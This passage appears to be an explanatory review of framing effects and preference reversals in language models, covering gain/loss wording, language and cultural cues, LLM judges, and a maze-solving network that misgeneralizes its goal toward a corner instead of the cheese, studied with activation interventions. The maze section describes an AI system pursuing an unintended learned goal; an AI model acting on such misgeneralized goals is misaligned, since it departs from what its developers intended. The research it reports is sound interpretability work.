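| Llama 4 Maverick | 84%, 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, the wording reversed the usual choice of four of the six models. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still took the safe option more often than not under loss wording. All six answered without extended reasoning, since they had to reply with a single letter and Chandramouli and Gernand turned off Gemini's thinking step.

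The smaller gaps with cards don't show that information makes a model less sensitive to wording. The prompt format changed too, since a model with cards first chose what to read and then answered in a second turn. Most of the cards also counted against the gamble. In the outbreak, for instance, they said its effect would be delayed by about two weeks and its side effects were unknown.

Reasons against the gamble can shrink the gap between gain and loss wording even if the wording matters as much as before. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing the safe option are 2 under gain wording and −2 under loss wording. It then chooses the safe option 88 and 12 per cent of the time, a gap of 76 points. If the cards add 4 to the log-odds under both wordings, the percentages become 99.8 and 88, and the gap falls to 12 points. Something like this may have happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Loss wording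 lowered its log-odds by 2.1 both with no cards and with four, while the gap across all versions of the scenarios fell from 30 points to 8.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students, who decided for themselves how many cards to open. Decisions showed a 19-point gap when students opened at most one card, but no clear gap when they opened more. The students saw each topic in only one frame, with the gain scenarios first, so the topic or tiredness could explain the difference.

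### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models learn to work through a problem in writing before they answer, while conversational models usually answer directly. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared the two in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, giving three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people. Changing gains to losses or reordering the options hardly affected the reasoning models, which included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both changes affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat.

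However, changing gains to losses in this study altered the outcomes themselves. One pair offered a choice between an 80 per cent chance of winning 5,000 dollars and a certain win of 3,500, and the loss version turned the same amounts into losses. Someone who wants the highest average payoff should take the gamble in the gain version, where it is worth 4,000 dollars on average, and the certain loss of 3,500 in the loss version. Ge and colleagues therefore count a chooser as consistent if it swaps options between the two versions.

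By this measure, a person who prefers a sure gain but gambles to avoid a sure loss is also perfectly consistent, because they swap options too. People usually choose this way in the disease problem, which may partly explain why people in this experiment seemed less sensitive to framing than the conversational models.

Reasoning models nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff. Their choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal payoff maximiser, compared with less than 0.5 for the leading conversational models. But in the disease problem both options save the same number of people on average, so calculating the averages does not favour either one, and the wording could still affect the choice.

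To find the source of the difference, Ge and colleagues compared open models that exist in both a conversational and a reasoning version. In the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, the version trained for mathematical reasoning chose much more like the payoff maximiser. For Olmo 3, they also tested copies saved after each stage of fine-tuning. The reasoning version already behaved this way after the first stage, in which a model learns from example answers, and the two later stages had no systematic effect.

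These comparisons make training for mathematical reasoning a plausible cause, though the versions may differ in other ways. The smaller conversational Olmo model began its own fine-tuning from a copy of the reasoning model taken after that first stage, so it had received some of the same training, but it still behaved like a conversational model. Perhaps the effect depends on whether a model works through the numbers before it answers, and later training can remove that habit.

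Simply asking for mathematics didn't have the same effect. Most conversational models chose less like the payoff maximiser when asked to add a brief mathematical explanation than when asked to add a single sentence. The prompt asked for both a choice and an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify its choice afterwards.

### High-stakes advice from newer models

Reasoning models respond to wording when they give advice. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about medical, financial, career and legal decisions. Each prompt gave either the chance of a good outcome, such as 60 per cent, or the chance of not achieving it, 40 per cent. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

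The answer changed with the wording in 32.4 per cent of matched cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that had been very consistent with gambles, changed its answer in 32.6 per cent, and GPT-5 in 33.4 per cent. The rate was 23 per cent for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 63 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, so these rates may not apply to their current models.

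Very few of these changes were preference reversals, with only 0.63 per cent of cases going from yes to no or from no to yes. The most common change was from uncertain under gain wording to no under loss wording. In a follow-up with three models, answers to different frames disagreed much more often than repeated answers to the same frame, so random variation doesn't account for the changes.

The type of question may explain the contrast with the gambles. A model can calculate which of two gambles pays more on average, but no calculation shows whether a 60 per cent chance of success justifies an operation. Even a model that reasons carefully has to make a judgement, and the wording can influence it.

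### Votes, stereotypes and stated principles

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports an even larger effect of wording in a voting game given to 82 models from 11 families. Everyone in the world votes for A or B. Those who choose A always survive, while those who choose B die if too few others choose B. One version of the game states this directly. The other states that B voters die if more than half choose A, and that everyone survives if more than half choose B.

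The two versions describe the same rules except when there is an exact tie. The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of trials with the first version and 68.8 per cent with the second. The Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the DeepSeek models' rate rose only from 25 to 35 per cent.

A drive for cooperation could produce this reversal, but the second version also never states that A is safe whatever other people do, so the reader has to work this out. Its wording may also make a model predict that more people will vote for B. In an exploratory comparison, 81 per cent of answers to the second version were B with thinking off and 25 per cent with it on. These answers may come from different models, but the result is what one would expect if thinking helps a model work out that A is safe.

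In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) studied framing in tests of fairness. In one test, they gave eight fairly small models a short story and asked which of two people a question described, although the story didn't contain the answer. The models' answers followed social stereotypes about twice as strongly when the question was negative as when it was positive or neutral. In another test, which used prompts about stereotypes, all eight models gave more harmful answers when the wording was positive.

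A single biased disposition triggered by negative words can't explain both results. Models may instead have learned to refuse requests that sound hostile, which would protect them in the second test but not in the first. When Lim and colleagues had the models consider the opposite wording, write fairness guidelines and revise their answers, the difference between frames in the first test fell by 92 per cent. The guidelines may have contributed to this drop, along with the opposite wording.

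Gu, Wang and Han (2025) present the multiple-drives interpretation more openly in *Alignment Revisited*, where they suggest that context activates different guiding principles in a model. They compared how often a model endorsed a general principle with how often it followed that principle in specific situations. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it usually gave neutral answers to the general questions.

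Many of these situations change the facts as well as the context. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and steered a car into one person to save five. It refused when the car would hit two people, but two deaths are worse than one, so this isn't a preference reversal.

The choice of a partner is a better example. GPT-4.1 preferred the more attractive person when it played a man called Peter, and the higher earner when it played a woman called Kate, whose looks and income matched Peter's. It attributed Kate's choice to compatibility and didn't mention her gender. But the model may have been predicting what a woman would choose, in which case the name changed its belief about the character rather than its own preferences.

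### Scoring answers alone and in pairs

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers. The judge either scores each answer alone or compares two directly, much like separate and joint evaluation in people. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that the two methods conflicted in 23.3 per cent of cases when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge.

This figure includes cases where two answers got the same score but one won the comparison. On a five-point scale, such ties are common even when the judge can tell the answers apart. Part of the apparent inconsistency came from rounding, since Wang and colleagues reduced the conflicts to 14.9 per cent by using a finer scale and averaging over the probabilities the judge gave each score.

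Comparison can also reveal real differences that scores don't show. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 could give scores from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. In 3,662 pairs, the scores were tied although one answer was better by a reference standard. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it picked a winner 98 per cent of the time and was right in 78.5 per cent of cases. Similarly, people in Hsee's music dictionary study needed a comparison to judge the number of entries.

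If two answers are about equally good, however, a model's choice between them may be random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave two sets of answers nearly the same average scores but still picked winners in direct comparisons, and often picked differently when asked again. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) likewise links judges' inconsistency to how close the two answers are in quality.

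Models that judge recorded speech may show a systematic reversal. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), speech with richer content won between 57 and 85 per cent of comparisons, depending on the judge, but had no consistent advantage when the judges scored each recording alone. Gemini 2.5's separate scores leaned towards the more concise speech. Attention could explain the reversal, because extra detail is easier to notice next to a recording that lacks it. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites research in which comparisons made both people and models favour superficial traits such as length and tone.

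### Inferred facts, text patterns and drives

A frame could affect a model in at least three ways. It could change what the model infers about the outcomes, it could resemble text that the model has learned to continue in a certain way, or it could activate a drive, such as a drive to avoid losses.

The first explanation is plausible for the outbreak, because a model, like a person, might read "200 people are saved" as "at least 200". According to the worst-case card, 400 people are not saved, which should correct this mistake. But GPT-4o-mini opened that card in 95 per cent of its four-card runs and still had a gap of 66 points. A missing fact about the safe option therefore explains its choices poorly.

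In the advice experiment, the models' ratings of risk rose by an average of 0.29 on a five-point scale under loss wording. The wording may have changed the models' beliefs, or the ratings may only have justified the advice, since the models gave both in the same answer. A better control is to ask the model in separate conversations, one for each frame, how many people it expects to survive under each option. Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal activity.

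Zhang and colleagues restated the probabilities in one standard form, which cut the rate of changed answers in three models from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent. This confirms that the way the probability was written caused most of the changes, but it doesn't favour any of the explanations, since they all predict similar answers when both prompts state the probability in the same way.

Learned text patterns are a particular concern with famous experiments. When GPT-4.1 could read cards, it took the safe option in at least 89 of 90 runs in every scenario except the outbreak in which "400 people will die". There it did so in 66. GPT-4o showed a similar drop. This version closely resembles the disease problem, which probably appears many times in the models' training data. But it is also the only version that mentions deaths, so Chandramouli and Gernand can't tell whether the familiar wording or the mention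 of deaths mattered. An experimenter could test this with an unfamiliar story about deaths that uses different numbers.

Paraphrases help show whether a model responds to the meaning of a frame or to particular sentences. With cards available, GPT-4o-mini's gap varied by 35 to 48 points between three versions with the same numbers and frame. A drive to avoid losses should depend mainly on what the model stands to lose, which was the same in all three. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3, the gap with cards varied by at most 12 points, so the argument against such a drive is weaker for them.

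An effect that disappears when a model reasons probably came from a shortcut or a missed inference. A model with a lasting drive to avoid losses should use its reasoning to find the option that avoids them, just as a hungry person can plan a route to a bakery. Li and colleagues' brain scans similarly suggested that people follow the frame when they put little effort into a choice.

The effect's disappearance doesn't completely rule out a drive. Reasoning could let a stronger goal, such as giving a consistent answer, override a weak drive. A reasoning model might also recognise the disease problem and give the answer it has learned is correct. To check for a drive, researchers could give a model a choice worded in terms of losses and then, in the same conversation, an unrelated task in which it can buy insurance or make backup copies. If the loss wording made the model more cautious in the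 second task, and this effect persisted with both paraphrasing and reasoning, a shortcut tied to particular sentences would not explain it well.

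## Prompt language and cultural cues in language models

Translating a question reframes the same choice, provided the translation preserves the options and outcomes. Researchers ask a model the same question in several languages, or add a nationality to the prompt, and compare the answers. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) reports that a model condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese.

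Telling a model to answer as an average person in a particular country, such as China, gives it a new task, so a different answer isn't a preference reversal in the strict sense. But these prompts show how a model answers when the prompt specifies whose view to give, which helps explain what happens when only the language changes.

### Chinese and English prompts

In the best-known study, from 2025, Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang gave psychological tests to GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5, 100 times each in English and Chinese. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes the results. In Chinese, both models portrayed people as more closely connected to their family and colleagues, and attributed behaviour more to the situation than to personality. They also more often rejected valid arguments with absurd conclusions, such as that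 cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants. Lu and Zhang call the effects medium to large.

In one test described in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT favoured an insurance slogan about "your peace of mind" in English and leaned towards one about "your family's future" in Chinese. But an adviser who only wanted to sell insurance would do the same if they assumed that a question in Chinese was about Chinese customers.

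Asking the same question 100 times shows precisely how a model answers that question, but not whether it would answer similar questions the same way. Sun and Wang (2025) object in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* that the original tests had only 4 to 12 items each. They wrote new tests with 30 to 60 items and gave them to eight newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The prompt language had no overall effect in any of the four main experiments, although it affected some models in some tasks.

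Sun and Wang's study wasn't an exact replication, since Lu and colleagues hadn't released their items. Sun and Wang also asked the models for reasons, and in the test about explaining behaviour, they told the models in both languages to respond as an average Chinese person. If a language affects answers by suggesting whose view to give, that instruction should remove the effect. Three of the eight models still gave different answers depending on the language, so this may not be the whole explanation.

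### Trolley problems in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested far more languages, on 19 models that newer ones have since replaced. In each of 460 scenarios, a self-driving car with failed brakes had to hit one of two groups, which differed in age, sex, fitness, social status, species or number. Jin and colleagues translated the scenarios into 107 languages and presented the options in both orders.

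Variation in a model's preferences between languages, measured as a standard deviation, ranged from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B, apparently in percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B always saved people over pets in most languages, but did not always do so in a group that included Georgian and Filipino. In another group, which included Hungarian and Kazakh, it saved fitter people about half the time. This indifference doesn't reverse a preference for fitter people in other languages.

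Some of this variation might have appeared within a single language. When Jin and colleagues paraphrased the scenarios five ways for two Llama models, at least four of the five versions got the same answer in only 76 per cent of cases. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would have to compare translations with paraphrases of the same scenarios.

### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

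A model that receives a dilemma in Chinese usually also reasons in Chinese. To separate the language of the dilemma from the language of reasoning, Li and colleagues gave nine models dilemmas in English and Chinese and told them which language to reason in. The models judged whether the narrator was in the wrong, using 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 from a Chinese collection.

On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language moved the share of guilty verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the story. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same. Yet for most models, changing the story's language altered about as many individual verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas as changing the reasoning language did. The changes caused by the story's language must have cancelled out more often, whereas reasoning in Chinese more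 consistently made the models lenient.

To find out whether the models' priorities had changed, Li and colleagues fitted the equation

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d\, m_d$$

where *P* is the probability of a guilty verdict and $m_d$ measures how prominent a moral consideration *d*, such as harm or loyalty, is in the story. A model with different priorities should have differently ranked weights $\beta_d$. Their ranking hardly changed between conditions, with an average correlation of 0.88. The main change was in $\beta_0$, the model's general severity. If a story has log-odds of 0.3 in English and $\beta_0$ falls by 0.5 in Chinese, the probability of a guilty verdict drops from 57 to 45 per cent. The usual verdict reverses although every consideration keeps its weight.

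This counts against the idea that Chinese activates a separate set of values. Li and colleagues say so in their discussion, but later write that individual examples show "genuinely different moral frameworks". The analysis of all the dilemmas is better evidence than selected examples. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found a similar pattern in 13 open models and six languages, where verdicts differed much more than the reasoning behind them.

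Differences in reasoning effort may also contribute. The models' reasoning was about a quarter as long in Chinese, and shorter reasoning tended to accompany lenient verdicts. Setting the same limit on reasoning length in both languages would help test this.

### Giving the model a nationality

In Lu and colleagues' study, an English prompt that began "You are an average person born and living in China" produced answers much like the answers to Chinese prompts. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and Baker tested the earlier models GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. They found that naming a country in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to those of that country's people for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories.

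Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, combined the two methods in six models, including GPT-4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They used a survey that scores countries on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism. The table shows how far the models' scores were from each country's, summed over all dimensions and models.

| Prompt | Distance from the US | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
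| English, no nationality | 655 | 1,350 |
| English, nationality of the country compared | 682 | 948 |
| Chinese, no nationality | 868 | 1,145 |
| Chinese, nationality of the country compared | 855 | 1,059 |

Models told in Chinese to answer as Americans were hardly closer to the US than models given no nationality, and much further away than models prompted in English. If language mattered only because it suggested a nationality, stating the nationality should have removed the difference between the two languages. Either something else about the language affected the answers, or the models followed the instruction less well in Chinese.

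The models differed widely, which the totals don't show. GPT-5 and both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the US than to China whatever the prompt, although DeepSeek is a Chinese company. Luther and Brown also asked what "the average person" feels, without saying where that person lived. A model could reasonably assume that the person was American when asked in English and Chinese when asked in Chinese, so its answers could change without any change in its values.

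### How stable are the measurements?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that surveys may not measure any lasting cultural values in models. They gave 180 questions from international surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options and asked for either a number or the full text of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

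Khan and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer and asked each question three times, so random sampling isn't a good explanation for the differences between formats. They also shuffled the answers between formats 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce differences as large.

In a second experiment, the models judged cover letters rewritten to sound, for example, more individualistic or more collectivist. On three of the six cultural dimensions, preferences clearly differed depending on whether the models compared two letters or rated each one alone, as in Hsee's experiments with people. Asking the models for reasons before the rating also clearly changed preferences on three of the six, sometimes by much more than the switch between comparing and rating did.

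Prompts that named a nationality didn't make the models answer like people from that country. Even with the better of two prompting methods, the models' answers were on average 1.9 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. This is compatible with the improvement that Tao and colleagues found, because a model's answers can move closer to a country's answers and still be far from them.

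Khan and colleagues also tested an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. They reproduced unequal preferences when the model had to favour one country, but when they added a neutral option, the model chose it every time. The forced choice may have turned a tiny leaning into an apparent ranking. The neutral answer isn't conclusive either, since a model could have learned to give it regardless of how it behaves in other situations.

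These results make broad claims about a model's culture hard to defend, but they don't directly refute an effect of language. Khan and colleagues didn't report varying the prompt language, and a format used in both languages can't by itself explain a difference between the answers, though that difference might disappear in another format. A stronger test would be to ask every question in several formats in each language and check whether Chinese shifts the answers in the same direction each time.

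Moral verdicts may be more stable than survey answers in some respects. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), superficial edits to a dilemma had little effect on the verdict, while changing the narrator's point of view or the order of verdict and explanation had more. Most of the unstable verdicts were on borderline cases, where a small change in severity would reverse them.

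### The foreign-language effect in people

People's moral judgments can also depend on language. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. They argue that a foreign language provokes less emotion, so an intuitive aversion to killing has less influence. On this account, language weakens one of two competing dispositions, which resembles the multiple-drives interpretation of preference reversals.

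Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found the effect in a dilemma about pushing a man off a footbridge, but not in one about diverting a trolley. Using a foreign language reduced emotion in both, but this reduction didn't account for the change in judgment. Geipel and colleagues propose that people have less access to moral and social norms in a foreign language. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that a foreign language creates an unfamiliar context, in which people's usual associations stand out less. This explanation is closer to the attention reading.

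People who become more willing to push the man may feel less aversion to causing harm, or they may give more weight to the number of lives saved. Psychologists can separate these explanations with "process dissociation", which adds dilemmas in which the harm does more damage than it prevents. Suppose people decide by costs and benefits 40 per cent of the time, and in the remaining cases refuse to cause harm five times out of six. The table uses these invented figures to show how often they would refuse.

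| Language and effect | Harm saves more lives | Harm does more damage |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 50% | 90% |
| Foreign, refusal falls to four cases in six | 40% | 80% |
| Foreign, costs and benefits decide 52% of the time | 40% | 92% |

The usual dilemma gives the same result for both explanations, but the added dilemma tells them apart.

The effect extends beyond moral judgment. *Thinking in a Non-native Language* describes research in which using a foreign language also made people less sensitive to whether choices were worded as gains or losses. The effect also occurs with languages learned early. *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* links people's responses to which of their languages is dominant, and *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* reports the effect for regional languages.

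The comparison with models is loose. In people, the effect depends on whether a language is foreign to the person using it, so either English or Chinese can be the foreign one. Li and colleagues tested only these two languages, so they can't tell whether the models' leniency comes from Chinese in particular or from any language other than English.

### Four explanations and their controls

A model might answer differently in different languages because it infers a different audience, imitates different text, receives a question whose meaning changed in translation, or has separate values that different languages activate.

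| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different audience | Name the same audience and country in every language | The difference disappears |
| Different text | Train copies of a small model after swapping the content of the two languages' texts by translation | The difference reverses |
| Changed meaning | Translate the question back into the original language | The back-translated question gets the same answer as the translation |
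| Separate values | Change the model's internal features for language and keep the prompt the same | Choices on many unrelated tasks shift together |

The audience explanation needs only one goal, giving an apt answer. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) offers some support for it. Six models, prompted in nine languages, rated the acceptability of acts such as tax evasion and informal payments to officials. When the story left it unclear whether public institutions worked properly, ratings varied more between languages than they did for unrelated personal dilemmas. When the story specified that the institutions had failed, the variation was not clearly greater than for those dilemmas. A model could be using the language to guess where the story takes place.

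Powdthavee prefers another explanation, that explicit mentions of corruption trigger a uniform response learned in training, which hides differences between languages. Naming the country in every language, without describing its institutions, would help decide between the explanations. The evidence is tentative, because the planned comparison between unclear and explicit stories missed statistical significance (p = 0.086). The differences were also small, with a standard deviation across languages of at most 0.34 on a five-point scale for the unclear stories.

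Imitation of training text is most plausible as an explanation on political topics. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and that a study in *Nature* found Chinese state-controlled media in training data. Training text could also instil a lasting drive, but that drive should then affect answers on topics the text doesn't cover.

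Translation errors seem unlikely to explain Li and colleagues' main result. They repeated the experiment with Google Translate, and changing the reasoning language still had about twice the effect of changing the story's language. Two bilingual speakers also checked some of the stories. Back-translation would also be useful, but it can miss errors. For example, a word may be stronger in Chinese than in the original but still be translated back to the original word.

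None of these studies reports changing a model's internal features for language, which would be the most direct test for separate values. A positive result would still be ambiguous, because those features could also affect which audience the model infers, so researchers would need to name the audience in the prompt. An inferred audience would be a poor explanation if adding the features for Chinese to an English prompt, with readers in Denver as the stated audience, still made the model more lenient and changed how it divided a bonus among a team.

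## A maze-solving network with two apparent goals

Researchers have run internal tests of this kind on a much simpler system, a neural network that steers a mouse through mazes to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right corner. When researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right instead, as if the network had learned two goals.

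Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the network for their research on goal misgeneralization. It has 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At each step, it receives an image of the whole maze and either moves the mouse one square or leaves it in place. It has no memory of earlier steps. The mouse starts at the bottom left, and because the mazes have no loops, only one direct route leads to any square. During training, the cheese lay on a random free square in the top-right 5×5 area. Reaching it earned 10 points and ended the game, while reaching the corner earned nothing. By the end of training, the mouse got the cheese almost every time.

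Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied how the network behaves when the cheese can be anywhere. Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, supervised the project. The network could have had separate drives for cheese and for the corner, which different mazes activated to different degrees. It could also have had a single goal, cheese, but located it incorrectly. Or cheese in an unfamiliar place might have had too little influence on the network's calculations to change the mouse's direction.

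### Decision squares

If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the mouse's route can't show which of the two it is heading for. Mini and colleagues therefore looked for mazes with a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training area.

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The table shows how accurate the model was without each distance, and how often the same relationship appeared in 13 networks, including this one, that differed in the size of the training area.

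| Distance | Accuracy without it | Networks with the same relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, in a straight line | 75.9% | 13 of 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, along the route | 81.9% | 13 of 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% | 9 of 13 |

Mini and colleagues take the accuracy of these predictions as evidence that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. The predictions show that the choice isn't simply random, but a single goal could also produce predictable choices, as when a shopper always goes to the nearer of two shops.

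The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier post about the same project, describes a maze in which the mouse goes four squares out of its way to get the cheese. In another maze, where the cheese is further from the corner, it won't go two. Shard theory would predict this, since training rewarded the network for approaching cheese only near the corner, and a shard should be most active in situations similar to those in training.

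The apparent effect of the route's length could have come from random errors. The network chooses each move partly at random, so a longer route gives the mouse more chances to make a wrong move. If it had a 98 per cent chance of making the right move each time, it would complete a 5-step route without a mistake 90 per cent of the time and a 30-step route only 55 per cent of the time, even if its drive towards the cheese were equally strong in both cases. Turner and Grietzer therefore edited some mazes by hand and looked only at the first move from the decision square. Lengthening the route to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance reliably made that move less likely to be towards the cheese.

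### Why straight-line distance matters

A longer route changes the option itself, because the mouse needs more steps to reach the cheese. But the straight-line distance between them can change while the number of steps stays the same, and it is then a cue in the sense used for the dessert trolley.

Consider an agent that plans its route and values rewards less the longer they take to reach. If it multiplies a reward *R* by γ for each of the *k* steps to get there, the reward is worth

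$$V = \gamma^k R$$

With γ at 0.9, cheese worth 10 points and 10 steps away by the shortest route has a value of 3.5, whether it is at the end of a straight corridor or two squares away behind a wall. The same is true for an agent that values both cheese and the corner, provided that it gives each a fixed value. If the mouse goes for the cheese behind the wall more often, a simple planner of this kind doesn't explain its behaviour.

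Turner had proposed this test before the project began and had used shard theory to predict the result, so a clear effect would have supported the theory. However, the evidence is weakest at this distance.

The main problem is collinearity. The explanatory variables are closely correlated, so it is hard to tell which of them has the effect. Cheese that is close in a straight line is usually close along the route too, and the correlation between the two distances was 0.89. This made the estimate of each distance's effect about twice as uncertain as it would have been if the two were unrelated. The team's first analysis had included a fourth distance, from the decision square to the corner, and the mouse seemed more likely to go for the cheese when this distance was greater. After a reader warned them about collinearity, Grietzer and Turner repeated the analysis in more detail and concluded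 that this effect was an artefact.

Only the three remaining distances had effects that kept the same direction when the researchers repeatedly split the data at random. But leaving out the straight-line distance to the cheese lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs it made no difference. Grietzer and Turner described their analysis as extensive but not rigorous. They were confident about the other two distances but only weakly believed in this one, and Turner later wrote that he shouldn't have made it a headline result.

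Straight-line distance could have a real effect even if the network has no cheese drive that nearby cheese activates. A network that can't count steps accurately might use straight-line distance as a rough guide to the length of the route. The network's design might also give nearby cheese more influence. Its convolutional layers combine information only from neighbouring parts of the image, so information about distant cheese has to pass through many layers before it can affect what the network computes about the mouse's surroundings. This second explanation would be closer to the attention reading.

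### Changing the network's activations

To find out what causes the mouse's choices, Mini and colleagues used activation interventions, which change a network's internal activations while it runs. They concentrated on a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of the channels, the researchers saw positive values at the cheese's location that moved when the cheese did.

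They then ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in these 11 channels with values recorded in another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In a test with 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to carry the cheese's location along with some other information that affects the mouse's moves.

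When the researchers set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a large positive value, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top right and often failed for places far from it. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network probably also tracks cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

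With the mouse at the start of the maze, they also calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activations without cheese from its activations with cheese. They then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every later step. In a test with 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. General damage to the network probably doesn't explain this, because the mouse could still find its way, whereas adding random numbers of a similar size made its moves incoherent.

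Subtracting the cheese vector often had exactly the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector weakened a general drive for cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was. Adding the vector didn't make the mouse more attracted to cheese either, as one would expect if the network had already detected it. Subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese had different effects in a few mazes, but the vector seems mainly to affect whether the network detects cheese at a particular place.

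A "top-right vector" gives somewhat better evidence of two separate mechanisms. To make it, the researchers compared each maze with a version in which the mouse could reach a square higher up in the corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the top right, but subtracting it didn't make this less likely. When the researchers added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector together, they got both effects. They suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give to the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. But the two mazes also differ in where the mouse can go, so the vector may only encode that a route to the corner exists.

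### The dispute over channel 55

A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues asked why they called channel 55 part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". The channel might encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since that is what should change when somebody moves the cheese.

One of the authors replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the agent towards a certain place, normally the location of the cheese. On this definition, changing the agent's representation of the cheese's location also changes the motivation. The author added that every motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that don't look like motivations, so a given channel will often seem to be "just noting where the cheese is".

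The commenter accepted that motivations consist of simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. If such an agent made complicated plans, it would be hard to predict how it would act on a false belief. The commenter preferred to keep the word "values" for parts of an agent that would allow reliable control. The author agreed that editing beliefs wouldn't allow such control, but was more interested in how training produces motivations.

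The disagreement is partly about words, but the commenter's distinction matters for explaining reversals. An agent that wanted to avoid cheese would need to know where it was just as much as one that wanted to eat it. Both agents could therefore have the same channel marking the cheese's location and differ in how the rest of the network used it. Turner and colleagues describe the 11 channels as inputs to goal-directed circuits, which fits the belief interpretation quite well.

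Grietzer gave a more specific reason to think that the channels are part of the motivation. Several of them mark the location of the cheese, but each seems to start a slightly different computation that makes the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 88 has almost the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 seems to work only in certain parts of the maze. If the channels were only copies of one belief that the whole network used in the same way, it shouldn't matter much which one the researchers edited.

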